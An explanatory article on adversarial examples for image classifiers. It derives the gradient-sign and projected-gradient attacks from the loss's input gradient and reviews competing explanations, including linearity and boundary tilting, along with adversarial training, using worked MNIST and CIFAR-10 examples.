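# The Input Gradient and Adversarial Images: How a Small Step Up the Loss Changes a Classifier's Answer

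## The gradient of the loss with respect to an image, and the steepest small step

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure tunes the constants in this arithmetic, called weights, on many labelled pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that anyone who knows a network's weights can make it mislabel a picture by altering the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, a name still used today, and found them with a fairly computation-heavy optimisation routine. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that one derivative and one small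 step are often enough to produce such a picture.

The gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the error. It is harder to explain why such a small step has so large an effect than to explain how to take it. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, while Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the reverse, that networks behave too much like linear functions. Both claims are about the shape of the surface formed by plotting the error over the space of all images, so testing them requires an exact definition of that surface.

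### Images, logits and loss

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels and therefore 784 values. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 in total. The number of values is the input dimension, d. Dividing each value by 255 puts it between 0 and 1, and the resulting values form a vector x, a point in d-dimensional space. A change to the image is another vector with d entries, the perturbation δ, and the altered image is x + δ.

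The network turns x into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z(1), z(2) and so on, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

If y is the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is ℓ(x, y) = −log p(y), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. For example, if three classes have logits 5, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the loss is about 0.066.

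The prediction becomes wrong when the logit gap, the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes (3 in the example), falls below zero. A rise in the loss does not guarantee this. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is right. With ten classes, a loss above log 10, about 2.3, means that the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so another class must have more and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the loss alone does not determine whether the prediction is right. Most attacks still work by increasing the loss, because it is smooth and the tools for differentiating it already exist.

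### Two gradients from one backward pass

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, also computes the input gradient g. In training, the computer holds the images fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to every weight, and shifts the weights a little to lower the loss. To compute g, it holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to every pixel value. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, describes the attack as adjusting the image to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the weights.

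Almost all of the computation is shared. Suppose that the first layer of the network forms h = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Backpropagation starts at the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, until it reaches a vector s that holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of h. For training, the derivative with respect to the weight that joins pixel i to unit k is sₖxᵢ, and there the algorithm normally stops. One more multiplication by the same weights gives the pixels' derivatives:

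gᵢ = Σₖ sₖWₖᵢ, or g = Wᵀs

In Inkawhich's code, the only extra work is one line that marks the image as a variable to differentiate with respect to. The usual backward pass then computes g along with the other gradients.

It helps to look at the other end of the chain too. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's logit is p(k), and with respect to the correct class's logit it is p(y) − 1. Carrying both down to the pixels and collecting terms gives

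g = Σ p(k) [∇z(k) − ∇z(y)], summed over the wrong classes k

Each bracket is the direction in which one rival gains fastest on the correct class, weighted by that rival's current probability. In the three-class example, the second class gets about 2.7 times the weight of the third. So the input gradient of the loss mostly points towards closing the logit gap, though with several close rivals it combines their directions. When the network is very confident in the correct class, every p(k) in the sum is tiny, so the gradient is short, but its direction can still be useful.

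### The best step under a budget

Close to x, the loss nearly coincides with its tangent plane. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ

Here g·δ is the dot product, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixels. To first order, the attacker wants the δ that makes g·δ as large as possible. The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise doubling δ would always double the gain. The budget, ε, sets this limit, but it has no meaning until we choose how to measure the size of a change, and that choice determines the step.

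The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ points the same way as g. The best step is therefore εg/‖g‖₂, the steepest-ascent step from calculus, and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget in this norm lets each pixel move by up to ε whatever the others do, and so the problem falls apart into d separate problems, each with an obvious answer: move the pixel up by the full ε if its derivative is positive and down by the full ε if it is negative. The best step is ε sign(g), and its gain is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, ε‖g‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this step by linearising the loss and named it the fast gradient sign method, FGSM for short:

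x′ = x + ε sign(g)

In practice, one then clips every pixel to the valid range. Most of the background in an MNIST digit is fully black, so clipping cancels the change at every black pixel the step would have darkened.

Both results are instances of one rule. For any norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value that g·δ can reach while δ has size at most 1. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state as a lemma that, to first order, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L2 norm is therefore its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of absolute values. Conversely, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, so if the limit is on the total change, measured by L1, the gain is ε times the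 largest single derivative in absolute value, and the best step puts the whole change into one pixel.

A gradient with three entries, g = (3, −1, 0.5), is enough to see the difference.

| Norm of the budget | Best step | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε(1, −1, 1) | 4.5ε |
| L2 | ε(0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | about 3.2ε |
| L1 | ε(1, 0, 0) | 3ε |

"Steepest" has meaning only relative to a measure of size, and each of the three steps is the steepest under its own, so their gains don't rank them. The sign step gains more partly because it is longer, with a Euclidean length of √3 ε, or about 1.73ε. An L2 step of that length gains about 5.5ε, more than the sign step does, but it moves the first pixel by 1.62ε, which the L-infinity budget forbids. To compare across norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the Lp budget grow as d to the power 1/p, which keeps the typical change per pixel the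 same. On that scale, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to an L2 budget of about 1.74.

The right choice of norm depends on human eyesight, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leave it open as a separate research project. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a practical argument for L-infinity. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to a change smaller than this at every pixel. The argument is sound for budgets up to about 1/255, but a common budget on CIFAR-10 is eight times that. At that size, the case for L-infinity rests on the observation that people still recognise the picture.

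The sign step ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so its length is the same whether the gradient is long or short. This is a convenience that has little to do with perception. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) say in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that they use the sign step because it makes the step size simpler to choose. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) leave the sign out of the method's formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents a widely used collection of attacks. Read literally, their formula moves the image along g itself, in the L2 direction, by a distance that shrinks as the network grows more confident.

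### Random changes of the same size

The effect of a gradient sign step depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose instead that a separate coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, so that every δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal chance. The altered image is exactly as far from the original as after a gradient sign step, in every norm mentioned so far. But each term gᵢδᵢ averages to zero, so the mean gain is zero. Because the terms are independent, their variances add up to ε² Σ gᵢ², which gives a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂. To first order, the random change therefore typically raises or lowers the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, while the gradient sign step always raises it by ε‖g‖₁.

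With three pixels the difference is small. The eight sign patterns on g = (3, −1, 0.5) give gains of ±4.5ε, ±3.5ε, ±2.5ε and ±1.5ε, so one random pattern in eight is the best one, and the best is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The advantage comes with dimension. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is 1 if a single pixel carries the whole gradient and √d if all the derivatives have the same size, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Real gradients lie somewhere between the extremes. If the derivatives followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be near 0.8√d, or about 44 on CIFAR-10, and a random pattern would have to land 44 standard deviations above its mean to do as well as the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call this the hallmark of adversarial noise: its coordinates add up, where those of random noise cancel. (How the gradient itself changes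 with d is a separate matter, and the ratio does not depend on it.)

The same thing happens under L2. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) note that two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a normalised dot product of only about 1/√d, or 0.02. A random step therefore raises or lowers the loss by roughly a fiftieth of the amount that an equally long step along g raises it. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a direction needs only a positive dot product with the gradient to raise the loss, given a large enough ε. Half of all directions have one, but in high dimension it is nearly always small, so they need a correspondingly large ε.

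Szegedy and colleagues compared optimised changes with random noise on MNIST before anyone wrote down the sign step. The changes they optimised against a small network gave it an error rate of 100 per cent, while Gaussian noise of about the same size gave 2.2 per cent. The 2.2 per cent is the informative figure, because the 100 per cent is guaranteed by a method that searches for changes that flip the label. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is the whole range from black to white, made the images hard for a person to read, but a classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

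Random noise is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a network trained on noisy images learns very little about what happens along the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that zero-mean noise is a very inefficient protection against adversarial examples. As control experiments, they trained networks on digits with added random noise of size up to ε. Those networks misclassified 86 or 90 per cent of gradient-sign images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89 per cent for a network trained without noise.

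### From long searches to one step, and back to several

The earliest attacks of this kind took repeated steps. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security, where an attacker wants a malicious file to pass as a harmless one. Their method takes the score whose sign decides between the two classes and moves the input a fixed distance down the gradient of that score. If the input leaves the permitted region, the method moves it back to the edge. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling. They worked out the gradient for several kinds of classifier, including a neural network with one hidden layer, for which they applied the chain rule all the way back to the input.

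Their demonstration on images used a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. It was trained on 100 digits to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change the pixels by a total of 5,000 grey levels, ten at a time, or about six levels per pixel on average (out of 255). The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although the picture only weakly resembled a 7. In a second test, on PDF files, the features were counts of keywords and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. This attack used the L1 step from the table above, raising the feature with the largest weight to its maximum before moving to the next.

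The neural networks in the same experiment looked much safer because their output passes through a sigmoid, a curve that flattens at both ends. The derivative of the score therefore carries a factor that vanishes as the score approaches 0 or 1, and for many malicious files the gradient was so close to zero that the search stalled almost at once. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the objective, which drew the file towards regions dense with harmless examples. This let the search progress and made the networks easier to evade. Inputs that could evade the networks had existed all along, but the flat gradient had kept the search from reaching them.

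Szegedy and colleagues fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest L2 change that produces it, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, instead of fixing a limit on the change and pushing the score as far as possible within it. They solved this problem approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the general method both papers use, which is to state evasion as an optimisation problem and then follow gradients if the model is differentiable. If it is not, as with a decision tree, the attacker can run the same algorithm on a differentiable stand-in.

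Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a faster method. The L-BFGS search took too much computation to run inside a training loop, whereas the sign step needs only one backward pass. The sign step is also a better test of explanations for adversarial images, because a harmful change found by a long search shows little about the shape of the loss. If a single straight step finds one, the slope at the starting image already contained most of the information needed.

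The usual attack today goes back to several steps. Multi-step ascent, better known as projected gradient descent or PGD (it descends the negative of the loss), repeats a small sign step of size α:

x ← Π(x + α sign(g)), with g computed afresh at the current x

Π is the projection that returns the image to the budget. Under L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, all on the 0 to 255 scale. A pixel that moves the same way each time reaches its limit after four steps and the projection keeps it there, but a pixel whose derivative changes sign can move back. FGSM is the case of one step with α = ε. If the signs of the gradient never changed, the small steps would end at the same corner that FGSM reaches in one step, so the extra steps help only where those signs change. *Adversarial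 Machine Learning Phases of Matter* (2019), which attacks classifiers of physical states, justifies small steps on the grounds that the gradient may change significantly over a large one. The definitions have hardly changed since, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still defines both attacks this way.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget. To investigate how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient methods would do no better, but weaker evidence about changes that no gradient leads to. They also found harmful changes whose dot product with the gradient at the original image is negative, so the tangent plane at x does not predict every harmful change nearby.

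### Adversarial training and input curvature

Adversarial training uses these attacks as teaching material. As the network learns, the procedure attacks its current version and trains it on the results. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum: find the weights θ that make the average of

max ℓ(x + δ, y), over all δ within the budget,

as small as possible. PGD supplies an approximate δ, and the weights then take an ordinary training step with that δ held fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on their gradient-sign versions. The dual norm shows what this mixture amounts to. To first order the second loss exceeds the first by ε‖g‖₁, so the average of the two is the ordinary loss plus (ε/2)‖g‖₁, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that such training penalises the L1 norm of the input gradient.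 The equivalence holds only as long as the first-order expansion does.

How long that is depends on input curvature, the rate at which the input gradient changes as the image moves. The matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, the Hessian, records it, and the next term of the Taylor expansion brings it in:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian H has 3,072 rows and columns, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along 3,072 perpendicular directions. Where they are all close to zero, the loss is locally linear, meaning it stays close to its tangent plane. Because g·δ grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², the linear prediction is accurate for a small enough step wherever the loss is smooth. The practical question is whether 8/255 is small enough. When the curvature along the step is positive, the loss rises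 by more than the linear prediction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure curvature by computing the gradient at two nearby images and dividing the difference by the distance between them. Many networks use ReLU units, which apply the function max(0, u), so their logits are made of linear pieces joined at creases. The second derivatives of the logits are exactly zero inside each piece, even when a step of realistic length crosses many creases and the gradient at its end bears little relation to the gradient at its start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore keep the distance between the two images finite, so that their measure can include changes in the gradient across creases.

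The cross-entropy loss can also curve upwards where every logit is exactly linear in the pixels, because softmax and the logarithm are curved functions. Curvature measured in the loss may therefore come from these functions as well as from the network that computes the logits.

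## A linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, where the gradient step is exact

Logistic regression is about the simplest classifier that has an input gradient. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the resulting score

s(x) = w·x + b

into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell the 3s in MNIST from the 7s, and used it to show their attack in a case that algebra settles completely.

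Let the label y be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 7. The model gives a 3 the probability σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and gives a 7 the rest. The correct label therefore has probability σ(ys), and the cross-entropy loss is

ℓ(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y s(x)))

The product y s(x) is the logit gap of this model, and its usual name is the margin.

### Why no other change in the box does more damage

Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels gives

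g = −y σ(−y s(x)) w

The factor σ(−y s(x)) is positive and the same for every pixel. The gradient therefore points along −w at every 3 and along w at every 7, and only its length varies within each class. Its sign is −y sign(w).

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ. Because the score is linear, this holds for changes of any size. Under an L-infinity budget the best change to pixel i again does not depend on the other pixels: it is −εy sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Together these changes make up the gradient sign step, which leaves a margin of

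y s(x) − ε‖w‖₁

The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so this step gives the highest loss anywhere in the box. The argument doesn't use a Taylor expansion. Multi-step ascent cannot improve on the result, because the signs of the gradient never change. Clipping the pixels to the valid range makes the fall in the margin smaller, but the clipped step is still the worst change available, since each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that lowers the margin.

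Suppose that each of the 784 weights is either 0.05 or −0.05. Then ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, and the gradient step at ε = 0.25 changes the score by 9.8. If an image of a 3 starts with a score of +6, the step lowers its score to −3.8, and the model's probability that it is a 3 falls from 99.75 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the sign of each pixel's change is instead chosen at random, the score typically changes by only 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35, and the probability stays about the same.

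The choice of step is exact for this classifier, but the linear approximation to the loss greatly underestimates how much the step raises it. At a score of +6, the model is so confident that the gradient is tiny, and the approximation predicts a rise of 0.024. The loss actually rises by 3.8, more than 150 times as much. Because the logits are linear in the input, the whole discrepancy comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

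### From 1.6 per cent error to 99

The model of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original test digits. After a gradient sign step with ε = 0.25 it misclassified 99 per cent. The formula for the margin lets us read more out of these two numbers. An image changes sides when ε exceeds

r(x) = y s(x) / ‖w‖₁

which is the image's distance to the boundary in the L-infinity norm. In the worked example it is 6/39.2, or about 0.15. Clipping aside, the experiment shows that r was negative for 1.6 per cent of the images and below 0.25 for 99 per cent of them, so almost the whole test set lay within one budget of the boundary.

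Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result with a linear softmax classifier of all ten digits. At the same budget, its error rate was 99.9 per cent, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 79.3 per cent. With ten classes, the gradient step is no longer guaranteed to be the worst one, because the gradient combines the directions towards several wrong digits.

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 grey levels, and is easy to see on an MNIST digit as grey mottling over the background. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget in a footnote, since it is far above 1/255 and could not be defended by the limits of 8-bit storage. They argued that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, each recording "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate a band of width 0.5 around each value, and that people read the altered digits without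 difficulty. That is a fair standard for a digit classifier, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the change is invisible.

They also remarked that a person would not readily connect the perturbation, a black and white pattern given by the signs of the weights, with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin (2016) disagreed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They thought the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is roughly what a sensible linear classifier should use. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) attribute part of the disagreement to the sign function. The weights around the edge of the image are close to zero but rarely exactly zero, so taking their signs makes them as large as the rest and produces a noisy border several pixels wide. When they took the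 L2 step on a similar model, the average 3 was clearly visible in altered 7s, and the average 7 in altered 3s.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues drew a general lesson from the linear case. If w has n entries of average size m, then ‖w‖₁ = mn, and the sign step moves the score by

εmn

The perturbation's L-infinity norm is ε however many pixels the image has, but its effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, n. With enough pixels, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compares this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture), because a linear model has to respond to whatever pattern best matches its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

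The formula treats m as fixed while n grows, but trained weights usually shrink as the number of pixels rises, which reduces the growth to about the square root of the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the score w·x is also a sum over n pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the score grows along with the change in the score, and their ratio stays the same. The ratio matters because a shift of 9.8 is large for an image scored +6 but small for one scored +600.

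Their counterexample uses two artificial classes of 100-by-100-pixel images. In both classes the left half is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and nearly equal on the right. To move an image with a black right half to the boundary, an attacker has to turn that half mid-grey, and a person would also place the result between the two classes. Changing the image by the same amount again produces a genuine member of the other class. No small change can fool this model, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

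### Tilting the boundary towards the images

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, the digits fill only a thin part of the 784-dimensional space, varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A flat boundary can cleanly separate the 3s from the 7s within this region and still tilt so far that it passes close to every image.

They measure the lean against a reference, the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average is closer. If μ₃ and μ₇ are the two averages, its weight vector is μ₃ − μ₇. The deviation angle θ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its w and this vector. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that for classes of equal size the average Euclidean distance from the images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

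½ ‖μ₃ − μ₇‖₂ cos θ

The average distance is greatest at θ = 0 and goes to zero as θ approaches a right angle.

A large angle need not cost any accuracy. Take a direction u of length 1 in which the images do not vary, so that u·x = 0 for every image once the data are centred, and replace the weights by

w′ = w + ku

For every natural image, w′·x = w·x, so its score and prediction stay the same. But the image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of w′, which grows with k. In the worked example, w has length 1.4, so an image scored +6 lies about 4.3 from the boundary. Adding a perpendicular u with k = 100 reduces this distance to 0.06.

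If the images vary slightly along u, turning the boundary changes some predictions, but very few. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data in which the variance along u is a millionth of the variance along the rest of w. In that case, turning the boundary from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle changes only 0.2 per cent of the predictions.

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, carried out the construction on the 3s and 7s. They trained a logistic regression model and then ran principal component analysis, which orders perpendicular directions by how much the images vary along them, from most to least. They took the last direction as u. It lies mostly in the outer pixels, where no MNIST digit has ink. Five models with k between 0 and 100 all had a test error of 2.0 per cent. For each model, they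 took a 3 that it classified correctly with 95 per cent confidence and changed the image until the model classified it as a 7 with equal confidence. The change needed shrank as k increased.

This demonstration proves that test accuracy does not limit how fragile a classifier can be. It doesn't show whether ordinary training ever tilts a boundary this way, because someone chose u and k by hand. A 2016 experiment by Tanay and Griffin gives better evidence on that question. They trained support vector machines on the same digits with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Under the strongest penalty the deviation angle was about 4 degrees. Under the weakest it was about 83 degrees, the training error was near zero, and the test error had begun to rise again. As the penalty weakened, the weights moved first into directions in which the digits vary a lot,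 then into directions in which they vary little. They never moved into directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because fitting the last few training images requires some variation.

The length of w explains why the penalty has this effect. The margin is ‖w‖₂ times D, the signed distance of the image from the boundary. When ‖w‖₂ is small, the loss is close to log 2 − ½‖w‖₂D, which is linear in D, so every image counts equally and training maximises the average distance, giving a θ near zero. When ‖w‖₂ is large, correctly classified images add almost nothing to the loss, and training turns the boundary in whatever direction is needed to correct the remaining errors.

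Tanay and Griffin produced the whole effect in their black-and-white classes by replacing 5 per cent of the images with noise. With regularisation, the deviation angle was about 3 degrees and the classifier remained robust. Without it, the classifier fitted the noise images perfectly, the angle rose to about 87 degrees, and barely visible speckle could change its answers. Regularisation did not prevent a large angle when they first rescaled every MNIST pixel to the same variance, a common preparation step. The best regularised model then had a test error of only 1.2 per cent but a deviation angle of about 86 degrees. Rescaling had amplified the pixels that hardly vary, so the penalty no longer discouraged the classifier from relying on them.

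*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives a rival explanation of why boundaries tilt. It attributes fragile boundaries to unfinished training, in which gradient descent converges much more slowly along low-variance directions and stops before the boundary has turned to a robust position. If that is the cause, further training should help, whereas it makes overfitting worse.

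### How far the two accounts conflict

Both accounts are about the ratio r(x) = y s(x)/‖w‖₁. The εmn argument describes how the denominator grows, and tilting describes how the numerator can be small compared with it. For classes of equal size, the average of r over the images works out as

½ w·(μ₃ − μ₇) / ‖w‖₁

This fraction is half a weighted average of the pixel differences between the average 3 and the average 7, where a difference counts as negative if its weight has the wrong sign. Weight on pixels that separate the averages well keeps r high, while weight on pixels where the averages barely differ lowers it, because that weight adds to ‖w‖₁ but adds almost nothing to the numerator. In the black-and-white classes, all the weight is on pixels that differ by the full range, so r is 0.5 for every image, regardless of the number of pixels.

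Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin are right that this is false in general, and the black-and-white classes are a counterexample. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already noted that a linear classifier can be both accurate and robust when the class averages differ strongly. The εmn argument still explains how a change that is slight at every pixel can close a given margin. High dimension also means there are more pixels, and more low-variance directions, on which a classifier can put unnecessary weight.

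The effect of an attack also depends on which directions the misaligned weight lies in. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) compares linear classifiers that are equally well aligned with the true one. The strength of an L2 attack depends on ε times the length of the misaligned part of w, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Moving the misaligned weight into directions where the inputs vary little reduces the spread of the scores, so the same ε shifts them more relative to that spread.

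Tilting does not explain all of the adversarial error on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues started a logistic regression model from the average 3 minus the average 7 and fine-tuned it with an L2 penalty, which keeps it close to the untilted classifier. Its error at ε = 0.25 was 59 per cent instead of 99, still more than half, and its error on clean digits was 4 per cent instead of 1.6. Some of the 59 per cent may not be real errors, since Galloway and colleagues found their altered digits ambiguous even to people. Still, the result fits the ratio better than it fits tilting alone. The deviation angle measures Euclidean distance, and a classifier with a small angle can have a large ‖w‖₁.

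Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, use an older theorem to identify the most robust linear classifier for each norm. When a flat boundary can separate the training images, the classifier that tolerates the largest L-infinity perturbation without training error is the one whose smallest margin, divided by ‖w‖₁, is largest. For L2 perturbations, the divisor is ‖w‖₂. This guarantee concerns the training image closest to the boundary and can be a poor guide to robustness on a typical image. For example, the unregularised support vector machine trained on the noise-corrupted classes is the most robust classifier in this L2 sense, but speckle fools it on ordinary images because a handful of noise images determined its boundary.

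### The adversarial logistic loss

Since the worst change is known exactly, training against it needs no search. Replacing each margin by its value after the attack gives the adversarial logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y s(x)))

The original formula of Goodfellow and colleagues also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for one of the two classes. Galloway and colleagues trace the slip to a label missing from the gradient and give the symmetric form above. An ordinary L1 penalty, which also discourages large weights, has a different structure:

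log(1 + exp(−y s(x))) + λ‖w‖₁

The L1 penalty is outside the logarithm, so it pushes ‖w‖₁ down with constant strength λ. The adversarial penalty is inside it, and its push is ε times the probability of the wrong class after the attack. In the worked example, the image that ends at −3.8 contributes a push of 0.245, nearly the full ε. An image that starts at +16 ends at +6.2 and contributes about 0.0005. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the adversarial penalty to fade once the model is confident enough, and called L1 decay the more pessimistic of the two. They offered as evidence a deep network that trained well on MNIST with adversarial training at ε = 0.25. With L1 decay on its first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5 per cent training error.

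Galloway and colleagues object that this is a single result on a different model, and that on the 3s and 7s the penalty does not disappear. The ratio r explains both observations. The margin after the attack equals ‖w‖₁(r(x) − ε), so increasing all the weights drives the loss to zero for images with r above ε and raises it for images with r below ε. The penalty can disappear only where the classifier can raise r above ε, and at ε = 0.25 it cannot do this for many 3s and 7s. Galloway and colleagues found that training stayed mostly in the range where the loss is almost linear, and in that range the adversarial penalty acts just like an L1 penalty with λ = ε.

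The final model classified about 96 per cent of clean digits correctly and 71 per cent after the gradient sign step, compared with 1 per cent for the original model after the same step. Its weight was concentrated on few pixels, which keeps ‖w‖₁ low but leaves some individual weights large. An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount, can exploit those large weights. Galloway and colleagues reduced the model's accuracy to chance by turning a small number of pixels white. A model trained without a defence withstood this attack better.

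An L1 penalty can still help when a linear classifier is trained adversarially. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), linear classifiers trained on attacked MNIST digits did worse on new attacked digits than on the attacked training digits. Adding an L1 penalty to the adversarial loss narrowed this gap, and increasing the number of input dimensions widened it.

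## Deep image classifiers, and how one step overturns a confident prediction

The logits of a deep network are not a weighted sum of the pixels, so a gradient sign step is not guaranteed to damage them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the step on GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. GoogLeNet labelled one photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a single step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two versions look the same to a person.

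GoogLeNet classified the pattern of signs by itself as "nematode", with only 8.2 per cent confidence. In a linear classifier, a pattern that favours "gibbon" over "panda" at a strength of 0.007 would do so about 140 times as strongly at full strength. GoogLeNet gave no class more than 8.2 per cent, so any linear behaviour it has is limited to images close to the photograph.

The value 0.007 is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the attack alters the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and is too small to change the 8-bit picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file might therefore erase the attack. However, rounding is generally a weak defence. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rounded every altered pixel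 to a whole grey level before checking whether an attack had succeeded. Using a long search instead of a single step, they still made Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, give a randomly chosen wrong label. The average L-infinity change was 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels.

The panda is one picture, and its starting confidence was modest. Error rates over whole test sets are better evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues measured these after one gradient sign step:

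| Classifier | Images | ε | Error | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. Without the attack, networks of this kind misclassified only about 1 per cent of MNIST digits. Under attack, the deep network made somewhat fewer mistakes on MNIST than the linear classifier but was much more confident in them. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so the step moved each value by a fifth of a standard deviation.

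### The linear hypothesis

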